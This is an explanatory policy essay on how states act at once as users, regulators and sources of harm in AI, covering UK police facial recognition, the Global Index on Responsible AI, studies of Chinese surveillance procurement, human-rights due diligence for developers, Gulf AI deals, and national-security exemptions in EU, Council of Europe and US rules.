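# Governing AI when the state is user, regulator and source of harm

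## Why a government's roles in AI conflict

Governments write the laws that AI companies must follow, test the most capable general-purpose systems (frontier models) for dangerous abilities, and buy AI for their armies, police forces and welfare offices. Some also use AI in ways that harm people, by accident or on purpose. Much of the difficulty in governing AI arises because offices under one leadership do all of this at once, so the official who should stop a harmful use may report to the minister who ordered it.

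The state comprises all of a country's public institutions, from the legislature and the courts to the army. Most government use of AI is in the executive branch, which runs the agencies, the armed forces and the police. Developers, the companies that train frontier models, must obey the executive but also want to keep it as a customer.

### Who answers to whom

A principal is a person or body on whose behalf another, the agent, acts. The agent must answer to the principal. "Accountability" is a looser word, but *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines it narrowly. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or a court, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, plans a public-sector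 register of the AI that police forces use, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*. Under Bovens's definition, the register becomes part of accountability only when somebody can question a police force about an entry and impose consequences for a bad answer.

In a parliamentary democracy, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate most of it to ministers, who delegate to civil servants and agencies. Each answers to whoever delegated power to them. When an agency buys an AI system, the supplier joins this chain of delegation because it now acts for the agency.

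Each link can fail. Voters judge a government every few years, on everything together, and they cannot judge a use of AI that they never hear about. Legislators often act after a technology is already in use. In mid-2026 a House of Lords committee asked the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, why she had let police extend live facial recognition (cameras that check passers-by against a watchlist) from mobile equipment to fixed cameras before Parliament had passed a law for it. She replied that a legal basis already existed and that forces needed a firmer framework to apply the technology consistently, as Biometric Update reported in *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. This is a weak form of accountability, because the committee could question and rebuke the minister but had no power to stop the cameras being used.

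The relationship between ministers and agencies suffers from what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who made it. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reported that each UK police force has largely decided for itself which AI tools to buy and how to use them. England and Wales alone have 43 forces. The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of the arrests or convictions resulting from live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Without that record, a minister can hardly account to Parliament for the technology's results.

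A government agency may not understand the AI system it has bought. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, point out that agencies need staff who can test a system before use, monitor it afterwards and decide when to retire it. An agency without them has to rely on what the supplier says about the system. The supplier answers to the office that signed the contract, and a person the system wrongly flags has no contract with either the supplier or the agency.

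Such a person can still go to court. Courts, auditors and ombudsmen are forums but not principals in the chain, so they can judge an agency even when its minister is content with it. A court can order a remedy, while ombudsmen and many audit offices can only expose a fault and hope that parliament will press the minister.

### User, regulator and source of harm

Government use of AI is mostly mundane. Prabhakar and colleagues list translation, fraud detection and the processing of administrative data. Governments have good reasons to adopt AI, since it can reduce routine work and make better use of scarce staff. Their role as regulators is just as familiar. The European Union's AI Act requires a company that provides a high-risk system to manage its risks, document the system, arrange for human oversight and keep monitoring it after sale.

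Governments advertise their third role, as a source of harm, the least. In February 2024, the live facial recognition system of London's Metropolitan Police misidentified Shaun Thompson as his brother, whose picture was on the watchlist. Police stopped him for questioning and warned that they might arrest him because he refused to let them take his fingerprints, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. That harm was a mistake, but governments can also cause harm on purpose, as when they use AI to track their critics.

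A state can properly both use AI and regulate it, since someone has to do each, but the roles create conflicting incentives. A user wants broad permission and quick delivery, while a regulator is supposed to ask whether that permission is too broad. An office that may have to pay damages has a reason not to look very hard for victims.

The Home Office has all three roles in facial recognition. As a buyer, it announced in January 2026 that it would raise the number of live facial recognition vans available to police from 10 to 50 and spend £115 million over three years on finding, testing and scaling AI for policing, Computer Weekly reported. According to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*, the government also plans to use live facial recognition for "general immigration enforcement", which is the Home Office's own responsibility.

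The same ministry is writing the rules. Its public consultation ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew 13,845 responses. Late in 2026 it announced a law that would require deployments to be "intelligence-led and proportionate", and an independent body with power to pause them. The Home Office told Parliament that it wanted a framework that would allow use of the technology "at significantly greater scale". It also plans to supply police with a new algorithm for searching recorded images, which it describes as highly accurate and free of bias in independent tests.

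In January 2026, the same month as the vans, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, after a search of recorded images wrongly linked him to a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he says he has never visited. They held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police, which ran the search, said its officers had made their own visual comparison before the arrest, but also conceded in writing that bias in the software may have contributed. The case is another example of the problem of many hands, because the Home Office was only indirectly involved. It funds and promotes the technology and, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*, holds millions of custody images, but Choudhury is claiming damages from two police forces and not from the ministry.

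The evidence so far does not settle whether the overlap makes the rules bad. A power to pause deployments would be a real constraint if the new body used it. In April 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge by Thompson and the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, finding that the Metropolitan Police's revised policy set sufficient legal limits. The force credits live facial recognition with 962 arrests in a year. A ministry that knows policing may also write more workable rules. But the overlap gives critics reason to check whether the new body will be independent of the ministry, and whether its remit will cover immigration enforcement as well as the police.

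### Which office, and what kind of deal

Several parts of the British state are involved in the same dispute, and they don't act as a single party. William Webster, the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, told the Home Office that an independent regulator should authorise high-risk uses in advance and that the rules should cover immigration enforcement, as Biometric Update reported in *Set and enforce clear lines for police biometrics, UK Commissioner tells policymakers*. The plans include merging his office with another regulator. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited five police forces and issued 107 recommendations.

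Working with a government means working with a particular office, which has its own budget, legal powers and reasons for wanting the work. A safety institute, a public body that tests frontier models, wants to know what a model can do, while a defence ministry wants to use it. The two are only partly separate, because both usually sit within the executive and a new leader can redirect either. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute and that much of its federal approach rests on executive policy. In January 2025 the incoming administration revoked the executive order that had directed federal work on AI safety. An office can keep its staff and signed agreements through such a change but end up serving a different purpose.

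What a developer takes on depends on the kind of deal.

In a testing agreement, the developer gives a safety institute access to a model, often before release, and the institute tests it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. The agreement need not involve much money, but the government gains knowledge. Knowing how a model attacks networks is useful to an agency whether it defends networks or attacks them.

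A supply contract makes the agency a customer. It brings the developer revenue and sets the terms on which the agency may use the model, including any restrictions the developer imposes. The dispute between the developer Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) is about such terms. Governments can also impose terms on developers by making government safety standards a condition of sale.

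National deployment and data-centre deals are larger and slower. A government may offer land, electricity, permits or money, and the company builds computing capacity in the country or provides its models across public services. The company often deals with an economics ministry or the head of government, who wants growth and national standing. Both sides find these deals hard to leave. A developer can stop answering a customer's queries within a day, but it cannot move a data centre, and a state that runs its services on a foreign company's models cannot easily stop using them.

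Voluntary accords are public promises that companies make to governments, or alongside them. Companies made a set of these commitments at the international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Such accords can describe good practice in more detail than a statute does, but a company that ignores one faces no legal penalty. Bad publicity may still count as a consequence in Bovens's sense, provided that somebody checks whether companies keep their promises.

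If a company has several of these deals with the same state, a dispute over one puts the others at risk. A developer that depends on a government for electricity will hesitate to refuse a request from its army.

### When the regulated party is another agency

Most writing on AI governance instead treats companies as the source of danger and states as the restraint on them, with good reason. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* describes how power over AI has moved into private hands. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022. The article's concern is that states are too timid to regulate, because each fears driving innovation elsewhere. And only a state can compel a company to act, or prosecute a criminal who misuses its product.

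Theories of regulation assume that a government is restraining a firm that wants profit and fears fines. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, asked what happens when the regulated party is itself a public agency. They reason that an organisation obeys a rule when obeying costs less than the expected cost of breaking it, and that a public agency has more reason than a firm to break it. A firm can often pass the expense of obeying on to its customers, while an agency manager has to win political support for more money. An agency also risks less by breaking the rule, because it has less to fear from competitors and has allies who can help it appeal. Penalties also work less well against an agency. A fine falls on the public that the regulator serves, and the regulator cannot credibly threaten to close down a violator such as the US Navy, which is their example.

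They tested this on two American laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act, under which public and private bodies run similar facilities. Public ones broke the rules significantly more often and were less likely to be penalized. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), and power plants and water utilities differ from police databases. But the mechanism does not depend on the type of facility. Secrecy would probably strengthen it, since the theory assumes the regulator knows about every violation, and a regulator of military or intelligence AI may not.

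An agency that loses a legal dispute can also get the law changed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, resisted environmental law while it built the Tellico Dam, lost a series of administrative and court decisions, and then obtained an exemption from Congress. Criminal law also does little to constrain public bodies. Bovens found in 2007 that most European countries gave them immunity from prosecution, and that only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted criminal liability for both central and local government.

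A regulator that comes to serve the party it should restrain is usually said to be captured. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define capture strictly, as regulation being repeatedly turned from the public interest towards that of an industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). A ministry that is lenient with its own police falls outside this definition, because no company caused the leniency. It is capture only in a wider sense that includes favouring another arm of the same government.

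Claims of capture in the wider sense need the same standard of proof. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. Their example is an 1892 letter in which a corporate lawyer, Richard Olney, assured a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission could be made useful to the railroads. Scholars have cited it ever since as evidence of capture, though it shows only what one man with a stake in the matter predicted. Likewise, the Home Office's several roles give it a motive to write lenient rules, but a critic who says it has done so has to show that the rules are lenient.

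When a government can't be relied on to protect people from AI, fines, licences and stricter ministers lose much of their force, and more depends on forums outside the executive and on what suppliers will agree to. Anyone deciding whether to work with a government on AI should first check the record of that government and the particular office, and then what the law lets them do. The next step is to consider the claim that an elected government should have the final say, which deserves a serious answer because voters can remove a minister but not a chief executive. If the work goes ahead, the parties have to keep safety testing separate from buying, write limits into the contract and find a way to learn whether the government keeps to them. The developer must also be ready to hold to those limits if the government retaliates. Building checks through courts, legislatures, international bodies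 and duties to people outside government takes the longest, but every developer needs these checks because an agency that one company refuses can often buy from another.

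## Checking a government's record before working with it

A national AI strategy is a poor guide to what a government does with AI because it describes plans. Even a binding law only describes duties that agencies may neglect. Prabhakar and colleagues compare the AI rules of seven countries and the European Union, but they say that they score what the rules provide on paper and do not estimate whether anyone enforces them. A company deciding whether to work with a particular ministry needs evidence of what the ministry has bought, what it runs, whom its systems have hurt and what it did when people complained.

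No single source covers a government's whole record. International indices give a first impression of a country, and public registers, where they exist, list individual systems. Purchase records show what an agency bought. Court cases and journalism show what happened to people afterwards, and developers sometimes find misuse in their own usage data. Nearly all of these sources depend on people being free to investigate and publish, so they are weakest for the governments that most need checking.

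### What the Global Index found

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey so far. The South African organisation behind it, the Global Center on AI Governance, released it in Cape Town in July, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. Country researchers answered up to 382 questions about 135 countries and territories, and a second team reviewed their answers. The researchers used public evidence from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025. Governments could not choose whether the Index covered them.

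Each country gets a score out of 100. Policies and government initiatives account for 60% of the score, civil society activity for 10%, and wider conditions such as the rule of law for 30%. The average is about 35. Adams and colleagues also looked for evidence that anyone was carrying out the policies, and found it in only 55% of the cases where a country had a policy on a given subject.

Governments do worst on their own use of AI. Adams and colleagues found that only 24 countries (18%) have rules requiring agencies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use. That count includes non-binding policies, so fewer than 24 probably have an enforceable duty. As part of carrying out an AI policy, 70 countries had run training courses and workshops, but only 28 had set up an independent oversight body.

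The researchers also looked for governments using "unacceptable risk" AI, meaning systems that seriously threaten human rights, the rule of law or democratic government. They searched under six headings:

- mass biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition in public spaces
- misuse in policing and criminal justice
- social scoring, in which a state rates people's behaviour
- discriminatory public services
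- cyberattacks, disinformation and influence operations that use AI
- AI weapons, or the use of AI in armed conflict

They could also report cases that fitted none of these. They used the EU AI Act's list of unacceptable uses as their reference, but the Index also includes military uses, which the Act exempts. They found credible evidence in 35 countries, and more than half of those cases involved mass biometric surveillance.

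Such a finding establishes less than its name suggests, because the researchers asked whether a government had deployed a system in one of the categories and did not grade the harm it did. A facial recognition scheme could still count even if a court had upheld it, as the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy. Ukraine is among the 35, and a reader would need to check whether that is because of its defence against an invasion or because of something it does to its own citizens.

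### How the penalty works

Documented misuse lowers a country's score by no more than a tenth. Adams and colleagues average the country's scores on the Index's five themes and multiply the result by 0.96 if they have documented one category of misuse, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more. Each further category therefore lowers the score by less than the one before. Researchers recorded at most one case per category, so a single pilot project and a nationwide camera network have the same effect.

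A country's multiplier is its final score divided by the average of its five theme scores, and it indicates how many categories caused the penalty. The table shows this calculation for seven countries.

| Country | Score before penalty | Multiplier | Categories documented | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 75.26 | 1.00 | 0 | 75.26 |
| Netherlands | 77.23 | 0.90 | 4 | 69.51 |
| United Kingdom | 72.33 | 0.93 | 2 | 67.27 |
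| China | 48.42 | 0.90 | 4 | 43.58 |
| United Arab Emirates | 40.14 | 0.96 | 1 | 38.54 |
| Myanmar | 12.20 | 0.96 | 1 | 11.71 |
| Turkmenistan | 11.31 | 1.00 | 0 | 11.31 |

The Netherlands would have come first without the penalty. It has as many documented categories as China, and three more than Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021. Turkmenistan, one of the most closed states in the world, has none. Much of the difference is probably because Dutch journalists, courts and campaigners can find and publish what their government does, so the counts don't show that the Dutch government abuses AI more than Myanmar's generals do.

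Adams and colleagues admit that governments are less inclined to publicise this kind of use than their other AI work, that abuses may go unreported where civil society is weak, and that open countries may suffer from "detection bias". They argue that the 35 countries are nonetheless diverse enough to show that the evidence can be collected. They also concede that a country committing serious violations may still score relatively well, as China does, ranking above 93 others.

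The ranking's design leaves other gaps. The choice of countries depended partly on where the organisers could recruit suitable researchers, and Russia, Iran and Turkey are not included. The evidence stops in September 2025, so the ranking doesn't reflect the Home Office's January 2026 announcement of 40 more facial recognition vans, or any change of government since that cutoff.

### What a clean record is worth

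Misuse is documented in 35 of the 135 countries, or 26%, but undetected cases could make the true number higher. Nobody knows how often misuse is detected, so the rates used here are invented. If evidence surfaced in only half of the countries where misuse took place, the true number would be 70 countries, or 52%. If it surfaced in 80% of them, the number would be about 44, or 32%. Both estimates assume that all 35 findings are correct.

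Someone judging a single government has to account for detection rates, which differ greatly between countries. Suppose there are 100 open countries and 100 closed ones, and 50 governments in each group misuse AI. If researchers catch 40 of the 50 in the open group, 60 governments have clean records, and 10 of those (17%) misuse AI. If researchers catch only 10 of the 50 in the closed group, 90 governments have clean records, and 40 of those (44%) misuse AI. The chance of misuse was 50% in both groups before anyone looked, so a clean record is real evidence of good conduct in an open country but almost none in a closed one.

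Secrecy makes a government's record look better than its conduct. This can happen within an open country too, since an intelligence agency can refuse freedom-of-information requests that a welfare ministry has to answer. The company should first ask who would have reported a problem. If the country has no free press, no independent courts and no campaigners working on the subject, the lack of reports should count for very little, and the company has to look for evidence that does not depend on such reporting.

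### Registers of government algorithms

A public register is the most direct evidence of what an agency runs, because the agency supplies the entries itself. Adams and colleagues single out Canada, the Netherlands and Colombia.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments that use automated systems in decisions about individuals to assess the systems' impact and publish information about them. The government has added a register of AI uses across federal agencies, which it still labels a "minimum viable product", meaning a basic first version. The Netherlands has a central Algorithm Register, an Open Government Act that gives the public a legal right to government information, and a procedure for assessing a system's effect on fundamental rights before an agency deploys it.

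Colombia's rules require the most detail. A joint directive from its Attorney General and Ombudsman requires public bodies to disclose each system's purpose, the data it uses and who developed it. High-impact systems are subject to extra duties, and people can obtain either the source code or a meaningful explanation. But the directive dates from 30 September 2025, the last day of the Index's evidence period, so Colombia gets credit for a rule that its agencies had not yet had time to act on.

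Canada and the Netherlands are among the 35 countries with documented misuse, and Colombia is not. A register evidently does not prevent misuse, though it may help outsiders find it. Outsiders also cannot tell from a register what an agency left out, and many laws let police and intelligence agencies withhold the systems that matter most.

A register is most useful when compared with other sources. A company considering a contract with an immigration office can check the office's entries against its tender notices and its suppliers' announcements. If these show that the office has bought a face-matching system that is missing from the register, that omission is much more informative than ten complete entries for translation tools, and the company can ask the office about it before signing.

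Purchases can also be hard to trace. In a foreword to the Index, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme observes that governments usually adopt AI through many small choices about suppliers, platforms and office software rather than one visible decision, and that formal AI rules often do not cover these choices. A ministry may be running a powerful model because a supplier added it to a product the ministry already used.

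### What Chinese purchase records revealed

Purchase records can be informative even about an authoritarian government. China's Ministry of Finance keeps a database of government contracts, which Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used in *AI-tocracy* to study whether facial recognition helps the state suppress protest. They extracted nearly three million contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them to 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies. In 28,023 of these contracts, public security bodies, mostly police, bought from the companies. The researchers also identified 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a global database of news reports.

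They first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy cameras. Comparing each prefecture (the level of government below a province) with itself over time, they found that purchases rose in the quarter after unrest. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, was followed by a rise in purchases of 0.2 standard deviations. But some local change, such as an economic slump, might have caused both. The economists therefore isolated the unrest they could attribute to weather. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can determine whether people in a particular city protest too, and storms do not otherwise affect camera purchases. This method showed a larger effect, of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

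Then they asked whether the purchases work. Counting protests after a purchase would mislead, since police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how places with more or less police AI responded to weather that usually favours unrest. Their model is, in simplified form:

unrest = a × weather + b × police AI + c × (weather × police AI) + controls

The coefficient c shows whether police AI weakens the link between weather and unrest. In the main estimate, the weather effect at the average level of police AI (a) was 0.92, and c was −0.23. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI, the effect was about 0.69, a quarter lower. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by more than half, while cameras alone did not reduce unrest.

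Unlike the weather, the amount of AI in each prefecture was not random, so well-run cities might have had both more AI and fewer protests. The economists tested for this using AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no comparable effect. That makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The central estimate is also fairly imprecise, and two of its four versions are statistically significant only at the looser 10% level.

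The suppliers gained too. Companies that won their first police contract after a period of high unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and some of these were for commercial customers. They were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract came from another public body where unrest was similar. That is a large change from a very low base, since only 1% of companies with such police contracts exported at all. The economists could not observe motives, so they infer a political purpose from the timing of the purchase.

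The study makes it harder for a supplier to claim that selling to an authoritarian state's police is neutral. The product seems to have helped with political control, and the revenue and data helped the supplier grow. The economists caution that China's stability does not rest mainly on AI, and that its AI industry does not rest mainly on repression.

The study cannot show what effects frontier models have when the same governments use them, because its data end in 2020 and cover only facial recognition. A language model could read intercepted messages or draft propaganda, and its effect on protest might be larger or smaller. Suppliers may not benefit in the same way either. Police photographs are valuable training data for a facial recognition company, but the developer of a general-purpose model has many other sources of data and income. The method would also be harder to repeat because,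 unlike a contract for facial recognition, a subscription to a general-purpose model does not reveal its use.

A follow-up paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI and to buy it from China, especially after unrest at home. An earlier version reported no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. The imports coincided with a wider decline in the buyers' institutions, but that does not prove that the technology caused the decline, since a government that wants to tighten its control may both buy surveillance AI and weaken its institutions.

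### Human-rights due diligence, step by step

The usual procedure for turning such evidence into a decision comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, states have a duty to protect human rights, and companies have a responsibility to respect them wherever they operate, even where the state fails to protect them. The Principles are not a treaty, and no court enforces them as such. They call for companies to carry out due diligence, which means continually checking how their business might harm people and acting to address those harms.

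The company first assesses who could be harmed and how severely, ideally before it signs a contract. Severity depends on how grave the harm would be, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could put it right. If the company cannot deal with every risk at once, it starts with the most severe, even when a milder one is more likely, so it would address the risk of a wrongful arrest leading to torture before the risk of a thousand delayed permits.

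Assessment includes talking to the people at risk. A developer that wants to sell a fraud-detection model to a welfare office should hear from claimants as well as the minister. Where people cannot speak safely, the Principles suggest turning to independent experts and human rights defenders. These may be exiles, foreign researchers and lawyers who have represented defendants.

How the company must act on its findings depends on its part in the harm. If its own conduct causes the harm, it must stop. If it contributes, for instance by adapting a model to help police identify protesters, it must end its contribution and use its influence ("leverage" in the Principles) to reduce any remaining harm. If it is linked to the harm only through a customer or partner, as when a ministry misuses a general office assistant, it is expected to press the customer to change. A company without enough leverage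 should try to get more, perhaps by acting with other suppliers, and if that fails it should consider leaving. It should also consider whether leaving would hurt people, since a hospital may depend on the same contract as the police.

The company then tracks whether its measures work, using complaints and outside reports as well as its own data. It tells the public enough to judge its response, without exposing the people it has spoken to. Where it has caused or contributed to harm, it helps provide a remedy. It repeats the process when the product, the customer or the country's politics change.

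The assessment's main weakness is that the company controls it and has an interest in the result. The company pays for it, chooses the consultants and wants the contract. It can also complete every step and still make a bad decision. The Principles do rule out a common form of bargaining, in which a company uses good works in one place to offset a failure to respect rights in another. For example, providing free tutoring to a country's schools does not make up for helping its police to find dissidents.

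### The Gulf deals and OpenAI for Countries

The wealthy Persian Gulf monarchies have offered AI developers money, electricity and land on a scale that few democracies can match. In May 2025 OpenAI launched a programme called OpenAI for Countries. It helps governments build data centres and provides versions of ChatGPT for their citizens and public services, while partner countries invest in OpenAI's wider infrastructure. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI announced that G42, an Emirati technology company, would build a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and the American company Oracle would operate.

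OpenAI presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI" and to give countries an alternative to systems that authoritarian governments would use to consolidate power. It said it was working with the US government, which backed the Emirati deal. One plausible argument is that if Chinese companies will supply a government anyway, refusing changes little for the people who live there, and an American supplier may at least set some conditions. Beraja and colleagues show that autocracies readily buy surveillance technology from China. China's general-purpose models are somewhat worse than American ones but still useful. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, independent assessments in mid-2026 placed the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the best closed American ones.

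Critics object to the word "democratic". The Emirates allow no political parties, and in July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court sentenced 43 people to life imprisonment after a mass trial of government critics, which Human Rights Watch condemned as unfair. The New York Times reported in 2019, in *It Seemed Like a Popular Chat App. It's Secretly a Spy Tool*, that the Emirati government used the messaging app ToTok to track users' conversations and movements, which the app's makers denied. G42, OpenAI's business partner, is hard to separate from the security services because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. Other critics worried more about China. Chuck Schumer, who led the Democrats in the US Senate, complained that nobody had explained how the Gulf states would keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands.

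In July 2025 Wired published a message that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had sent to staff (*Leaked Memo: Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments After All*). Amodei acknowledged that taking Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators. But he argued that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without it, and that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard rule for a business to follow. He still opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf, because authoritarian governments could use control of the hardware for military or political advantage. He also recognised that potential investors in the next round gain some influence over the company. Two months later the Qatar Investment Authority invested in Anthropic's new funding round. Critics can fairly ask how long a company will resist the requests of a state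 whose money it needs.

Due diligence would differ across these deals. A purely financial investment gives the state neither a model nor user data, so the main risk is to the developer's independence. A data centre raises questions about who controls the machines, which customers may use them and what happens when local authorities demand data. Services for ministries most directly affect the people at risk, so the developer needs to know which offices will have access and whether these include the police or security services.

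The published record is of limited help in checking how Gulf governments have used AI. The Index documents one category of misuse each in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, and none in Qatar, Bahrain or Oman. But Adams and colleagues give Bahrain zero out of 100 for civil society engagement with AI, and the Emirates less than 2. No Gulf state appears on their list of developing countries with any rule or initiative on disclosing government algorithms. Misuse could go unrecorded under these conditions, so the clean records of Qatar, Bahrain and Oman deserve little weight.

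Consultation is harder too, since some of the Emiratis best placed to describe the risks are in prison or abroad. A developer would have to seek out exiles and defence lawyers before construction starts, while the government still wants the project and the developer can insist on limits to police access or on outside inspection. The developer has much less leverage once the data centre is running.

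Some other countries in the same programme need much less of this checking. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a data centre in Norway, which tops the Index and has no documented misuse. Norway's clean record deserves more trust than Bahrain's because Norwegian reporters, courts and campaigners would probably have exposed a serious abuse.

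## Finding what the law lets governments do with AI

The law limits what an office's next leader can order, whatever the office's record under past leaders. Many AI laws open with broad promises and then, in an article on scope, give the army and the intelligence services a national-security exemption from them. Readers need to find out who is exempt, who decides that the exemption applies, and what other law still binds the exempt office. An intelligence service exempt from an AI law still has to obey the constitution and any human rights treaty its country has joined.

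### The EU AI Act

Adams and colleagues attribute to the EU's AI Act alone about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries have gained since the first edition of their Index. But Article 2(3) exempts any AI system sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to any type of organisation, so it covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service as well as the service itself.

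The word "exclusively" limits the national security exemption less than it seems to. According to the end of Recital 24, part of the Act's preamble, a system that a company sold for civilian or police work falls outside the Act when an intelligence service uses it for national security. The same model can therefore be subject to the Act when the police use it and exempt when an intelligence service does.

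Whether police in the European Union may use live facial recognition in public places depends largely on the purpose they give. Article 5 of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) forbids it except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Even then, the country must first have passed a law allowing such use, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start at once and apply within 24 hours, but if the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

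A security service scanning the same crowd on national-security grounds needs none of this under the Act. Terrorism could count as either policing or national security, because it is one of the permitted police purposes and also the EU Court of Justice's example of a threat to national security. The government decides first which it is. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the European Commission and national authorities oversee the exemption until somebody brings a case, and that countries may interpret it very differently. The Court treats a national-security threat as more serious and more specific than the general risk of disorder. A supplier can hardly apply that test when it sells a system, because it does not know what threats the buyer will face.

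The Court could still narrow the exemption in Article 2(3). It ruled in 2020 that national-security measures fall outside EU law only when the government acts alone, without imposing duties on private companies. Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with that ruling because it exempts private bodies too. She also points out that EU data protection law still applies when, for example, an intelligence service's data came from an internet provider. The European Convention on Human Rights binds every member state regardless of the exemption.

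Her Verfassungsblog article ends by suggesting that the exemption may matter little in practice, because suppliers would have to build a separate product to benefit from it. That seems too hopeful, because a supplier can sell the compliant version to both police and spies, and the spies are then free to ignore the duties the Act places on users, such as human oversight.

Some of the duties on police are also not yet in force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed until December 2027 the rules for high-risk systems, including software that searches recorded images for faces. The restrictions on live facial recognition already apply.

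### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. The United States and ten other non-European states, including Japan and Canada, helped negotiate it.

A country that joins the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". "Related to" is looser than "exclusively", the word used in the EU's AI Act, and Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises this as a blanket exemption. The convention also excludes national defence entirely. Each country judges for itself what its security interests are, and the convention has no court to correct that judgement.

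The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) sets out limits on the exemption. The convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers dual-use systems when governments use them for purposes other than national security. Exempt activities must still comply with human rights treaties, so any interference with people's rights must have a legal basis and be necessary and proportionate. The explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation, but the European Convention on Human Rights is binding, and individuals can take their government to the European Court of Human Rights. Americans have no equivalent. The United States belongs to the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, but people generally cannot enforce it in American courts.

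The convention and the EU's AI Act both exclude national security, so neither makes up for the other's omission. The European Commission expects the Act to be the main EU law implementing the convention, and notes the Act's exclusion in a document on EU Monitor.

### US federal rules

The main American rules on how agencies use AI come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), not Congress. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued in April 2025, set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human. They must stop using any system that does not meet the requirements.

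None of this covers AI that is a component of a national security system. A federal statute defines that term by function, including systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons but excluding routine software such as payroll. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the high-impact safeguards for any system, although Vought encouraged them to comply. The public cannot see which systems agencies treat as exempt, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) leaves both categories out of the AI inventories that agencies must compile.

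Even where the safeguards apply, the agency largely polices itself. Its chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency normally has to publish a summary.

An agency can avoid the safeguards without a waiver by reading "high-impact" narrowly. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the government's personnel office, generally does not treat AI output as a principal basis for a decision when an official has independently reviewed the data and reasoning before adopting it. That is sensible if the official does a proper review, but if a busy recruiter only skims the output, the applicant may lose the safeguards when they would be most useful.

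The Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law, has given its chief AI officer even more power. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the officer can now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its prohibitions, as long as the exception complies with the law and government-wide policy. The directive prohibits arrests and searches based solely on AI output, and the officer could presumably waive that rule too.

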